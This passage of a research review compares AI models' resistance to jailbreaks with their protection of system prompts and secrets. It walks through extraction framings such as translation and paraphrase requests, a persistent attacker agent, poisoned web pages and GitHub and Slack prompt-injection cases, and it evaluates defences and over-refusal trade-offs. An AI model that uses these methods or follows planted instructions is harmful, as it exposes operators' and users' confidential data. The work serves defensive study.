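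In *IH-Challenge*, a later and better test, OpenAI researchers (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-5 mini on simple conflicts between instructions, such as a system prompt that forbids revealing a PIN and a user who tries to obtain it. Another model generated the attacks during training, and a program checked whether each response obeyed the higher-ranking instruction. The training again included no jailbreaks for harmful content.

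Unsafe responses on OpenAI's safety tests fell from 6.6% to 0.7% when the trained model had a safety policy in its system prompt. On one public test, its score for resisting attacks on passwords and other protected phrases also rose, from 0.86 to 0.94 when the rule protecting them was in the system message and from 0.76 to 0.91 when it was in the developer's message. On another password test, the original model already scored at least 0.98, so there was little room for improvement.

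Guo and colleagues took more care to avoid needless refusals. Some of their training examples looked like requests for a secret but concerned information that the system prompt described as public, so refusing them counted as a mistake. When the researchers left these examples out, the model scored slightly higher for safety (0.974 instead of 0.957) but much lower for helpfulness (0.613 instead of 0.773). A model can therefore score higher for safety by refusing more in general, but the model trained on all the examples was nearly as safe without doing so.

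The safety policy in the system prompt limits what this experiment shows about ordinary refusals. The policy made each harmful request a conflict between a user and a higher-ranking rule, as requests for secrets usually are. Training on such conflicts helped with both targets. A model that refuses a harmful request without such a rule may be relying on something else, and the experiment did not test whether the training strengthened it.

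### Models that protect one better than the other

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports scores for both protections on the same three models. Each score is the share of attacks the model resisted, and the jailbreak row gives the range across four kinds of harmful content.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks | 0.979–0.993 | 0.960–0.982 | 0.974–0.991 |
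| Theft of the exact system prompt | 0.832 | 0.881 | 0.993 |
| Theft of a password in the system message | 0.965 | 0.947 | 0.982 |

The open gpt-oss models were about as good as o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, but users extracted their system prompts far more often. The failure rate was 16.8% for gpt-oss-120b and 0.7% for o4-mini. Jailbreak scores would therefore have given a business choosing between these models almost no information about how well each would protect its system prompt.

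Results differed even between the two kinds of secret, as the larger gpt-oss model protected passwords better than the smaller one but whole system prompts worse. Three models are too few to measure a correlation. The jailbreak scores are also close to the maximum, so harder attacks might have revealed a difference.

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) compared 34 models on ten simulated applications, using 210 of the strongest attacks that players devised in a closed trial of an online game. The best and worst models stayed much the same when the researchers strengthened the defences, but changed with the type of attack, such as extracting the context or making the model misuse a tool. This suggests that resistance to attack isn't a single quality. However, the researchers grouped attacks mainly by how they reached the model and which output they affected,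 so these types don't neatly separate attacks that produce harmful content from those that expose secrets.

Experiments on a model's internal features also suggest that refusals of harmful requests are partly separate from refusals to answer questions about the model itself. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) tested the effect of suppressing groups of these features in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Suppressing one group reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55%, while the model still refused or deflected every question about itself. Suppressing a different group reduced refusals and deflections of questions about itself from 100% to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%.

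After the researchers suppressed the second group, the model mostly replaced formal refusals with polite evasions, and a separate judge found that it disclosed little more than before. Questions about the model itself are also only a rough substitute for requests to reveal a secret in its context. The result is evidence against a single mechanism behind every refusal, but the model may keep secrets through a mechanism other than refusal.

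In an experiment in *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), models disclosed a protected value in 52 of 895 trials, and in 27 of those 52 they quoted the value while declining the request. The same kind of refusal would be safe if the request were for a synthesis route, because the model would not have written the route. Training a model to refuse more often could therefore improve its content safety without preventing these 27 leaks.

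### The missing experiment

| Evidence | What it suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forged reasoning obtained both harmful content and secrets (Ye and colleagues) | Shared cause | The attack imitates a trusted source and doesn't change the task |
| One technique obtained both harmful content and system prompts (McCauley and colleagues) | Shared cause | A vendor's report without success rates |
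| Training on ranked instructions improved both protections (Wallace and colleagues; Guo and colleagues) | Partly shared cause | More refusing may explain the earlier gain, and the later one relied on a safety rule in the prompt |
| Hidden instructions raised both success rates by similar factors (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*) | Shared weakness for hidden instructions | Different attacks and scenarios for each target |
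| Removing the confidentiality rule changed little (Rahman and Kim) | Leaks need not involve a bypassed rule | One model from 2024, attacked through web pages |
| Models with similar jailbreak scores differed in prompt theft (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*) | Separate causes | Three models, with jailbreak scores near the maximum |
| Different internal features affected different refusals (*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*) | Separate causes | Disclosure itself hardly changed |
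| Over half the leaks came with a refusal (*Subjects, Not Authors*) | Refusing and keeping a secret are different skills | No matching test with harmful content |

None of these studies applied the same task framings to both targets and also varied the protecting rule. An experiment that did so would ask each model for forbidden content and for a planted secret, plainly and in the same framings, and would run every request with and without a rule in the system prompt. If $P_t(f)$ is the success rate for target *t* under framing *f*, the effect of the rule is

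$$E_t(f) = P_t(f \mid \text{no rule}) - P_t(f \mid \text{rule})$$

Suppose customers who plainly ask for the supplier's price get it 95% of the time without a rule and 5% with one. The rule's effect is 90 percentage points. If a request for a table succeeds 95% of the time without the rule and 80% with it, the effect falls to 15 points, so asking for a table reduces the rule's protection by 75 points. In Rahman and Kim's ablation, the effect was zero for the original attacks and about 6 points for the later pages, so the rule gave little or no protection that the routine wordings could reduce.

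The content half of the experiment is harder to design, because removing a rule from the prompt doesn't remove a model's safety training. Researchers could use material that a model provides freely unless a rule forbids it. McCauley and colleagues got round such a rule, which barred a health assistant from giving medical advice. Researchers could then repeat the test with harmful requests on versions of a model from before and after its safety training.

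Placing both the forbidden text and the secret in the context would also help, because the model would then have to copy text in both cases, and its knowledge would make no difference. Each framing would need several wordings, since Rahman and Kim's success rates ranged from 0% to 100% across versions of a single page. The judge should check whether the output contains the protected text, even if the model says it is refusing.

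If the same weakness undermines both the rule against producing forbidden content and the rule against revealing confidential information, the same framings should weaken both. If asking for a table reduced protection of a secret by 75 points but did not reduce protection against forbidden content, developers would have to look for a separate cause in how the model handles confidential text.

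## What deployed systems show

Researchers usually test a model through its API, the interface that lets a developer's program send text directly to the model. Customers mostly use it inside a product, where the operator adds instructions, limits what the model's tools can do, and may run filters and monitoring. These measures can make a product much safer than the model alone, but careless instructions or a connection to private files can make it less safe.

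In its system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, the company's chat site, than through the API with no system prompt. The site's system prompt contains safety instructions. Anthropic also largely corrected some shortcomings of Claude Mythos 5, including in child safety, by updating that system prompt while it worked on a training fix for later models. Developers who use the API write their own system prompts, so they would not get such a correction automatically.

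### ChatGPT and the model behind it

Rahman and Kim tested whether the kind of poisoned web page that had worked on GPT-4o would make ChatGPT leak a secret. They put a made-up secret into a conversation on their own account, published four pages on the web, and asked ChatGPT to summarise them. ChatGPT did not leak the secret in any of the 48 valid trials. Through the API, GPT-4o had leaked it 70% to 100% of the time on three of these pages.

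None of the 48 trials across the four pages produced a leak, but the 95% interval includes true leak rates of up to 7.4%. For each of the two pages with 20 trials, the upper limit is about 16%. The other two pages had only eight trials between them. Most of the pages were written for the API agent, whereas a real attacker would adapt them to ChatGPT.

The researchers could not see how ChatGPT works internally, so they list five explanations that they couldn't tell apart. ChatGPT may have been running a different model. Its browsing tool may have stripped out the hidden instructions, or a separate classifier may have caught them. Its system prompt may have been stricter than the one in the laboratory. Or leaks may be easiest to stop in the reply, which is the only place the test looked for secrets. The test also used no live connector (a link to an outside service, such as an email account).

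The comparison with the API is much weaker than the figures suggest. In the laboratory, the successful pages got the agent to attach the secret to a web request. The ChatGPT test counted only text shown to the user, who had supplied the secret. A page could have failed because ChatGPT had no suitable way to send the secret out, even if the model was as easy to mislead as in the laboratory.

Rahman and Kim conclude that something above the base model stopped the leak, but their own list of possible explanations doesn't support going that far, because it includes a different model. On one page, ChatGPT openly refused, saying that the page held only a placeholder and that it would not disclose the value. They take this as a sign that a classifier was checking the input, though a model could give the same reply without one.

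### Apps that other people build on ChatGPT

Apps built on ChatGPT have done much worse, though against a different attack. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that someone has set up with their own instructions, files and tools, often to publish in OpenAI's store. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 5% of a list of 349,000 custom GPTs and found 14,904 of the sampled apps still available. They used one fixed prompt for each of seven attacks, and report that 92.2% of the apps revealed their system prompts.

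The body of the paper gives 92.9%, which matches its counts by category. Those counts add up to about 4,650 apps, because the researchers included only 200 from each of two catch-all categories that held most of the sample. That is still enough for a reliable percentage, but its meaning is less clear because it covers every app, including any whose creator never asked the model to keep its instructions secret. The researchers also had no original instructions to compare with the responses, so plausible instructions that a model made up could have counted as a leak.

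The other six attacks tested content safety on the same apps.

| What the attack asked for | Share of apps that complied |
|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions, through role-play | 96.5% |
| The system prompt | 92.9% |
| A phishing email | 91.2% |
| A message to trick someone into giving up a work login | 80.1% |
| Code that records keystrokes, through role-play | 69.5% |
| Sources of pirated software, through reverse psychology | 51.4% |
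| Answers from a persona without rules | 6.0% |

Both protections failed in most apps, but this is weak evidence that the failures share a cause. If 92.9% of apps reveal their instructions and 96.5% comply with the role-play, at least 89.4% must do both, even if the two failures are unrelated.

Ogundoyin and colleagues also tried the attacks on eight of OpenAI's own models in ChatGPT. None revealed its system prompt, but all eight failed at least one content safety test. For example, the role-play attack worked on GPT-4o, and the reverse psychology attack worked on o1. The paper gives only a yes or no for each attack on each model, so repeating the tests might produce different results.

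All eight models refused to write the phishing email that 91.2% of the custom GPTs wrote, so creators' instructions may have weakened content safety too. The age of the models probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because GPT-4 was among the eight, and the custom GPTs that identified their underlying model gave it as GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo. However, a model's identification of itself is not always accurate.

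### A persistent attacker against 363 models

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* covers a much wider range of models, but not finished products. The researchers tested 363 models listed on 6 October 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models through one API. They gave each model the same short system prompt, which contained a random 16-character code and a rule never to reveal it. The attacker was an AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, steered by a human researcher. An attack succeeded if the exact code appeared in any response.

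The agent got the code from 296 of the 363 models. Another 17 were unusable, for instance because they produced only audio, so the success rate among usable models was about 86%. The agent also got the code from four models released later.

The agent had no fixed number of attempts per model. Once a model revealed its code, it left the queue, and the agent continued with the rest. In one stretch the agent worked unattended for about five and a half hours and added 59 models. The study recorded which request first succeeded against each model, including the four late additions.

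| What the successful request asked for | Models |
|---|---|
| A translation of the instructions | 125 |
| A paraphrase of them | 93 |
| A form filled in with details from the conversation | 21 |
| A version adapted for another country | 19 |
| A change to their layout | 6 |
| Anything else | 36 |

Transformation tasks and format requests account for 264 of the 300 captures. The counts don't show which of these framings work better, because the researchers tried translation into French first and used the others only on models that had resisted it. Translation into French captured 116 models, about a third of those that could answer. A request for a simpler English version captured 67 of the remaining models, which numbered at most 230, for a success rate of at least 29%.

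Those 116 models revealed the code through translation even though the system prompt explicitly forbade it. In Rahman and Kim's laboratory tests, a rule against disclosure in any form was enough to stop GPT-4o on their pages, so a rule that works on one model can't be relied on to work on others.

However, the results don't show how much the framing helped. Even the opening request asked for a translation, so it is unknown how many of the 116 would have given the code to a user who simply asked for it.

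The agent failed against most of the newest leading models, including Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and every version of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 in the catalogue. About 2,700 further conversations late in the campaign produced a single capture. Newer models were not always safer, since the agent succeeded against GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 but failed against GPT-5.

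Guarding a code is also a narrow test of confidentiality. Gemini 3.8 Flash never revealed its code, but it leaked private facts in nearly all of the office tasks that Guo, Chen and colleagues had selected because they caused leaks. A model can protect a string it has been instructed to guard and still disclose private facts that nobody has labelled as secret.

### One request or a whole campaign

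In the capture-the-flag study, 82% of models (296 of 363) leaked at least once during a campaign. Sahu and colleagues counted single requests, and found that structured notations extracted something from 68% of system prompts. Because the studies counted differently, the larger number doesn't mean that the agent's requests were better or its targets weaker.

As with jailbreaks, repeated attempts raise the chance that a model leaks at least once. If every model leaked in 2% of independent attempts, 85 requests to each would produce a leak from about 82% of them. In the real campaign, many models leaked on the first request, but a model that leaks once in hundreds of attempts still has the same weight in the final figure as one that leaks every time.

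A persistent attacker can also learn from each answer. *Just Ask* describes an attack on GPT-5.2-codex that took 11 turns. The agent posed as a fellow researcher, asked about one kind of rule after another, and finally requested a supposedly fictional template based on what it had learned. The result resembled the structure of a real system prompt, but a resemblance is weaker evidence of a leak than the reproduction of an exact 16-character code. Tests of single requests would miss this kind of attack. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, point out that each question in such a series can look harmless, and that an attacker can piece together a prompt from several partial answers.

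Which figure to use depends on who a business expects to face. If the garden furniture shop is worried about an ordinary customer who asks for a table, the single-request rate is more relevant. The rate over repeated attempts matters more for a competitor who wants the supplier's price, because the competitor can try every day and only has to succeed once.

### Scores for successive models

Companies often run the same tests on successive models, so system cards can show whether resistance to jailbreaks and protection of confidential information improve together. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports jailbreaks separately from attempts to extract a secret from the system prompt. On four jailbreak tests, gpt-5-main, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models, scored within one percentage point of its predecessor, GPT-4o. But it did worse than GPT-4o on instruction hierarchy, the group of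 tests that includes attempts to extract the secret.

The scores diverged again in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol performed much like recent predecessors on jailbreaks and most kinds of harmful content, but scores for resisting instructions hidden in search results and other tool output rose from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.697 for GPT-5.4 and 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both kinds of score improved in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

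In Anthropic's recent models, too, resistance to prompt injection has changed separately from the handling of harmful requests. Anthropic rates Claude Sonnet 5 as comparable overall to Sonnet 4.6 on harmful requests but better at resisting prompt injection. With Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found somewhat more undesirable responses to single harmful requests than with other recent models. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the model's system card, notes that resistance to indirect prompt injection improved.

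| Model and comparison | Harmful content | Secrets or injected instructions |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main against GPT-4o | Jailbreak scores almost unchanged | Worse |
| GPT-5.6 Sol against earlier GPT-5 models | Mostly unchanged | Better |
| GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol | As good or better | Better |
| Claude Sonnet 5 against Sonnet 4.6 | Comparable overall | Better |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 against recent Claude models | Slightly worse on single requests | Better |

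A company can therefore improve one protection without visibly improving the other, but the evidence for separate causes is only moderate. OpenAI builds its harmful-content tests from cases that existing models handle badly, which can hide progress on easier ones. Except in the GPT-5 comparison, the right-hand column mostly covers prompt injection, which can be used to extract secrets but also to make the model delete files or spend money.

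OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it had built. GPT-Red succeeded in about 0.05% of direct attempts, in which it acted as a user trying to override the system prompt, and in 3.77% of indirect attempts, made through text that the model read while working. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, these rates apply to attempts in OpenAI's test environments and do not give the chance of a breach in a real product.

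GPT-6 Astra scores 99.99% against direct attacks and 99.79% against indirect ones. Harder injection attacks from Gray Swan AI still had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts, down from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also gave Astra office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, each of which had a safe solution. Astra sent data where it shouldn't have gone in 4.3% of these tests, compared with 14.1% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding a policy on when to ask for confirmation lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate to 8.8%, but Astra's was about the same, at 4.5%. Near-perfect obedience to the system prompt evidently doesn't prevent every leak, perhaps because a model can misjudge who should receive something even when no attacker is telling it to break a rule.

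### Leaks from real products

System prompts often leak from commercial products. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* mentions public collections of prompts from more than 30 AI products, including the programming tools Cursor and Replit. It also describes a 2023 attack on 36 commercial applications, 31 of which were vulnerable. Ten of the companies confirmed the flaws.

Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents*, by alphasignalai, reports that within about a day a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator posted what he described as the model's full system prompt, 1,585 lines long. The next day, he posted screenshots of the model complying with high-risk requests. Yet Fable 5 was among the models that did not reveal their code in the capture-the-flag study. The two results are compatible because the system prompt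 is a long set of working instructions, while the code came with an explicit rule to protect it. Anthropic also leaves Claude some discretion over sharing a system prompt.

The more serious cases involve private data and an assistant doing ordinary work. In 2025, the security company Invariant Labs reported an attack in which a developer asks an assistant to look through the open issues (user reports and requests) of a project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. An attacker has written instructions into one of the issues, and the assistant follows them and publishes data from the developer's private projects. In 2024, a message planted in a public channel of the workplace chat service Slack similarly caused its AI assistant to leak data from private channels through a link. In 2025, Microsoft registered an information disclosure flaw, known as EchoLeak, in its office assistant, Microsoft 365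 Copilot. It allowed a prompt injection to work without the victim clicking on anything.

In the GitHub case, the assistant could read text from strangers, reach private data and publish what it found in a single task. As with the meeting summaries, nothing in the user's request gave the assistant a reason to refuse. OpenAI addressed a similar route in ChatGPT by restricting its browsing tool. According to the August 2025 system card, once ChatGPT had used a connector, the tool could open only stored copies of web pages, so it could not send private data to a live site.

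## Defences and what each one protects

OpenAI's restriction on ChatGPT's browsing tool works even when an attack fools the model, but most defences work only if the model or a separate program detects the attack. Further training or better instructions can help the model do this, while a separate program checks the model's inputs and outputs. These defences can protect against harmful content, leaks or both, depending on what they can detect.

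### Training on more kinds of task

If models summarise harmful documents because safety training rarely covered such requests, adding the missing examples should help. In *Cross-Task Defense*, Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) followed up the comparison of tasks on Llama 2 by trying this. They paired long harmful documents with refusals and mixed 10 to 2,000 of these pairs with 20,000 ordinary instructions. They used these mixtures to train the 7B versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2 to refuse harmful documents in one task at a time: summarising, translating, judging sentiment, restoring capital letters or writing the next sentence.

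Training with about 500 refusals worked best, and adding more brought little improvement or made the models refuse less. Restoring capitals remained hard to defend. After training with 500 refusals for that task, Llama 2 restored the capitals in 75% of harmful documents, and with 2,000 it did so in 85%. When the researchers spread 500 refusals evenly across the five tasks, the figure fell to 30%, even though only 100 of the examples involved capitals. Variety seems to have mattered more than quantity, perhaps because a model that sees refusals in several tasks learns to base them on the document.

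Refusals also carried over to tasks not used in training. After training on 500 examples of refusing to summarise harmful documents, Llama 2 processed 38% of harmful documents in the other four tasks, compared with more than 90% after ten examples. Training on any other single task left that figure between 54% and 62%. Fu and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate on summarising, the most vulnerable task. The Llama 1 results support this advice less strongly, because summarising was the worst task to train on with 500 examples and the best only with 2,000.

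The training also made Llama 1 refuse harmless documents. It summarised 99% of ordinary news articles after training with ten refusals, 82% after 500 and 22% after 1,000, while Llama 2 never fell below 97%. News articles are an easy test, though, because they look nothing like the harmful documents. The moderator's extremist leaflet is a harder test, and this training teaches a model to refuse to summarise it.

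Chen and colleagues also encountered over-refusal when they tried to fix the multiple-choice weakness in Llama 3.1 8B. They first trained the model only on refusals of harmful questions, and it started refusing harmless multiple-choice questions as well because it had learned to refuse the format instead of the content. They then trained on a mix of 210 harmful questions, each paired with a refusal, and 210 harmless questions in the same format. On 60 new harmful questions, the attack success rate fell from 65.0% to 0%. The model refused none of 60 new harmless questions and answered 93.3% of them correctly, compared with 86.7% before.

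Training succeeded, whereas the same model had mostly ignored an option to refuse when it was added to the question. However, the new questions had the same format as the training examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would also refuse to fill in a harmful form.

Neither study included secrets. The equivalent training for confidentiality would pair requests for tables of information the customer is allowed to see with requests for tables of information they aren't. OpenAI's training on conflicting instructions already included the harmless half of such pairs.

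### Judging the answer instead of the request

A model that judges the request to decide whether to help can change its decision when the wording changes. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 refused a request for technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks, but answered a request for the same details worded like an engineering problem.

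For GPT-5, OpenAI trained on the safety of the answer instead. During reinforcement learning, one reward model scores how well an answer complies with the safety policy (*s*) and another scores how helpful it is (*h*), both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

$$r = h \times s$$

A detailed but dangerous answer has an *s* of 0, so it earns nothing however helpful it is. If a bare refusal scores 0.2 for helpfulness and a safe general overview scores 0.6, the overview earns three times as much, because both have an *s* of 1. Explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives also raise the helpfulness score.

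To isolate the effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, one trained on answers and the other on refusals. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The version trained on answers was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe when the intent was plainly malicious. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored over one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, although the researchers think the extra failures were probably less severe. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of this version's answers to questions about illicit behaviour as safe, compared with 87% for the other version.

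In principle, judging answers should also help when the task changes, because dangerous instructions are just as dangerous in a table. The researchers did not test this by varying the task. GPT-5.2, which came after GPT-5, still failed most of the programming jobs in the study by Wu and colleagues. If OpenAI kept the same training for GPT-5.2, judging answers is not enough to prevent these failures.

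The method could protect secrets only if the judge had rules specifying what was secret and from whom. OpenAI's reward models apply a written policy to the prompt and the final answer, and a table containing a bench's cost price of £84 breaks no general policy. The judge would also need the shop's own confidentiality rule. The method encourages a general overview as a compromise, which is wrong for many secrets because even an overview of a confidential system prompt can be a leak.

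### Stricter instructions

An operator who can't retrain the model can still rewrite the system prompt, which takes little effort. Sahu and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B rewrite their confidentiality instructions as explicit rules. The new versions forbade disclosing any part of the protected information, told the model to refuse requests that would reveal it, and put confidentiality above the user's requests. The researchers then repeated their requests in 13 formats. The table gives average leak rates, calculated from their figures for individual formats.

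| Model | Structured notations, before | Structured notations, after | All 13 formats, before | All 13 formats, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 36% | 39% | 15% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77% | 25% | 39% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54% | 6% | 27% | 3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81% | 57% | 50% | 41% |
| Mistral Small | 70% | 16% | 48% | 5% |
| Phi-3.5 MoE | 70% | 38% | 53% | 14% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 54% | 20% | 29% | 5% |

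The proprietary models made large gains, and Mistral Small, Phi-3.5 and Granite, which have openly available weights, improved about as much. Llama 3 8B also has open weights but made only a small gain. Sahu and colleagues contrast it with the proprietary models, but it is an exception among the open-weight models too, and the study can't show why.

The same model rewrote the instructions and judged whether the answers leaked, which is a poor test design. The test also did not measure whether the assistants could still do their ordinary work. For example, a shop's AI assistant with very strict rules might refuse to discuss the returns policy and still score well.

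The wording of a confidentiality rule can matter as much as the wording of an attack. Rahman and Kim tested GPT-4o on pages written to make leaking the token look routine. With a short confidentiality rule, it leaked the token in 31.9% of trials. With a broader rule that named several specific behaviours and forbade passing on the token "in any form", it leaked in none of 120 trials. When the researchers removed that phrase and kept only the specific behaviours, it leaked in 39 of 80 trials (48.8%).

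The list of behaviours was therefore no better than the short rule. It may not have been worse, since the leak rate under the short rule was 40% in another run. Rahman and Kim infer from this that a rule must cover everything, because models don't generalise well from specific prohibitions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the list seems to have named some of the actions that the pages requested.

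Reaching 0% did not interfere with the agent's task, because the agent never needed the token. The shop's assistant does need the supplier's price to work out how large a discount it can offer, so a rule against using the price in any form would prevent that. The shop also cannot assume that a broad rule would work on its model, since many models in the capture-the-flag study did not follow one.

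Instructions can also improve content safety, as they did in the experiments with multiple-choice questions and programming jobs, but the model still has to apply them correctly each time.

### Detectors that read the input

A separate detector can check a page for attacks without also having to complete a task. Rahman and Kim asked GPT-4o mini whether each of their web pages contained an instruction to disclose or transmit a secret. It flagged all 80 copies of the poisoned pages and none of the clean ones. The same model had leaked the token in most trials when it summarised the poisoned pages as an agent.

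The judge's prompt described the behaviour to look for, so Rahman and Kim treat 100% as an upper limit. A general detector might miss a new kind of attack, and an attacker who knows about a detector can try to deceive it as well. The detector also adds a model call for every page the agent reads.

That detector looked for instructions hidden in web pages, but a customer may type the request directly. AdvGuard, a system that Nayan and colleagues built for this situation, first uses a small classifier to score each message for signs of system prompt theft. It also links each message to the most similar earlier one in the same session. If the linked messages form an unusually large cluster, a second classifier checks whether it looks like an attack or like someone editing a document. AdvGuard can then block the rest of the session.

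In tests that mixed attacks with harmless questions, AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of the attack messages and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless ones. It took about 33 milliseconds per message. With AdvGuard in place, two automated attackers recovered an exact copy of the system prompt at most 1% of the time.

Even a 3.4% false alarm rate could be too high for a shop. If ten of 10,000 messages were attacks, AdvGuard could raise about 340 false alarms to catch those ten. The second classifier also needs a cluster of at least 30 messages, so a customer who gets the instructions with one request for a table only has to get past the first classifier. AdvGuard has no access to the answer, the protected prompt or any documents the model reads, and it can't link attempts from separate accounts.

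A detector trained on jailbreaks may not recognise attempts to steal information. Nayan and colleagues found that Meta's PromptGuard 2 filter caught only about 35% of the messages from one automated attacker trying to steal system prompts, although it caught more than 90% in two other collections of attacks. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025), Xin, Chen and colleagues found that an earlier version of PromptGuard did much better against jailbreaks.

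Xin and colleagues ran ten jailbreak methods on 417 harmful prompts, with filters on the model's input and output. To measure false alarms, they paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic. Nearly every method could be detected by at least one filter. They conclude that studies of models without filters have probably overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice, but that filters still need a better balance between catching attacks and letting harmless prompts through.

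One of the ten methods disguises a harmful request as code completion, which makes it the closest to a change of task. The results for Llama 3.1 8B depended almost entirely on the filter.

| Filter | Attempts that the filter missed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 76% |
| Llama Guard | 20% |
| PromptGuard | 0% |
| GradSafe | 100% |

These figures include attempts in which the model refused or produced nothing harmful, so they are not attack success rates. Without any filter, the method obtained a harmful answer 38% of the time. The figures still show why it is little comfort that some filter would have caught an attack. A business has to choose its filters in advance, and if it runs all of them, it also gets all their false alarms.

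### Checks that read the output

A filter that reads only the answer may not detect what the user was trying to get. *Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SENTINEL, a content safety defence that reads the request and the answer together while the model is still writing. It looks for passages in the two that have similar meanings, on the assumption that an answer reflects what the user wanted. This removes much of the text an attacker added as a disguise.

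SENTINEL then measures how strongly the remaining passages activate the model's refusal direction. If $z_1, \dots, z_K$ are the extracts, $h(z_k)$ the activations for each one and $\hat{r}$ the refusal direction scaled to length 1, it stops the answer when

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h(z_k)\cdot \hat{r} > \tau$$

The researchers set the threshold *τ* two standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, so about 97.5% of harmless prompts should pass. With SENTINEL, jailbreaks succeeded less than 5% of the time on Mistral 7B and about 3% of the time on Llama 3 8B. SENTINEL requires access to the model's activations, so customers who use a closed model through an API can't install it.

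SENTINEL could block a summary that the moderator has good reason to want, because the leaflet and the summary have similar meanings and both describe violence. It would fail to block the shop's table. It might match the table to the customer's request, but nothing about a furniture price should activate the refusal direction.

A filter can protect a known secret by searching the output for its exact text. Rahman and Kim tested this on pages containing requests for GPT-4o to reveal a secret token, either unchanged or altered. Without a filter, the token leaked in 56.7% of trials. An exact-text filter reduced this only to 50.0%, because it caught only unaltered copies. An improved filter reversed the five alterations they had expected and stopped all of those leaks. They then tested three alterations that it could not reverse. GPT-4o produced one of the three reliably, and every copy in that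 form got past the filter.

A customer can unintentionally get around a filter that blocks confidential numbers. If the assistant says that the shop makes a 40% margin on a £140 bench, anyone can work out that the bench cost the shop £84, even though that number never appears. A filter that blocks "84" would also stop the assistant from saying that a table is 84 centimetres wide.

Nayan and colleagues also describe defences that change what the attacker can copy. PromptKeeper tests whether an answer reveals the system prompt and, if so, generates a new answer from a dummy prompt. SysVec stores the instructions as numbers inside the model instead of as text in the context. SysVec needs access to the model's internals, so most businesses that rent a model cannot use it.

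### Limits on where data can go

An allow-list of destinations blocks every web request to an address that the operator has not approved, whether the request contains a secret, an encoded secret or a weather query. Rahman and Kim also tested a stronger separation, based on a published design called CaMeL. One component, the planner, holds the secret and decides what to do but never sees the web page. Another, the reader, summarises the page without receiving the secret, so a hostile page can still corrupt the summary but cannot make the reader leak the secret.

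They compared these measures with SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to ignore instructions in text marked as untrusted. All the tests used agents based on the same 8B model and the pages that made the leak look routine.

| Defence | Leaks |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Untrusted text marked as such, without extra training | 38.8% |
| SecAlign | 32.5% |
| Allow-list of destinations | 0% |
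| Separate planner and reader | 0% |

SecAlign did stop the kind of attack it was built for. When a page simply told the model to ignore its instructions and print a phrase, the original model obeyed in all 20 trials and the SecAlign model in none. SecAlign had apparently learned to ignore text that looked like an attack, and the routine wordings did not look like one. On pages with those wordings, the difference between SecAlign and no defence could be chance, but there is no sign that SecAlign helped.

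The zero leak counts mostly follow from the design of the defences, as Rahman and Kim acknowledge. The allow-list blocks every web request that they would have counted as a leak, and the reader doesn't have the secret, so it can't leak it. The planner's result is a little less clear, because Rahman and Kim report no leaks in 100 trials of the more open attacks but elsewhere mention one slip by the planner in 100.

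The separation makes the agent less useful. It completed nine of ten ordinary summaries, but with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. Summarising is also an easy case, because the planner doesn't need the page's contents. If a user asks an agent to read and pay an invoice, the planner has to act on information from the untrusted document.

An allow-list works only if the operator can list the legitimate destinations, and even an approved destination may be public. In the GitHub attack reported by Invariant Labs, the assistant published private data on GitHub, which any allow-list for that assistant would have to include, so the operator would also need to control which projects the assistant can write to. An allow-list doesn't help the garden furniture shop, because the leak appears in the customer's chat window, where the answers are supposed to go.

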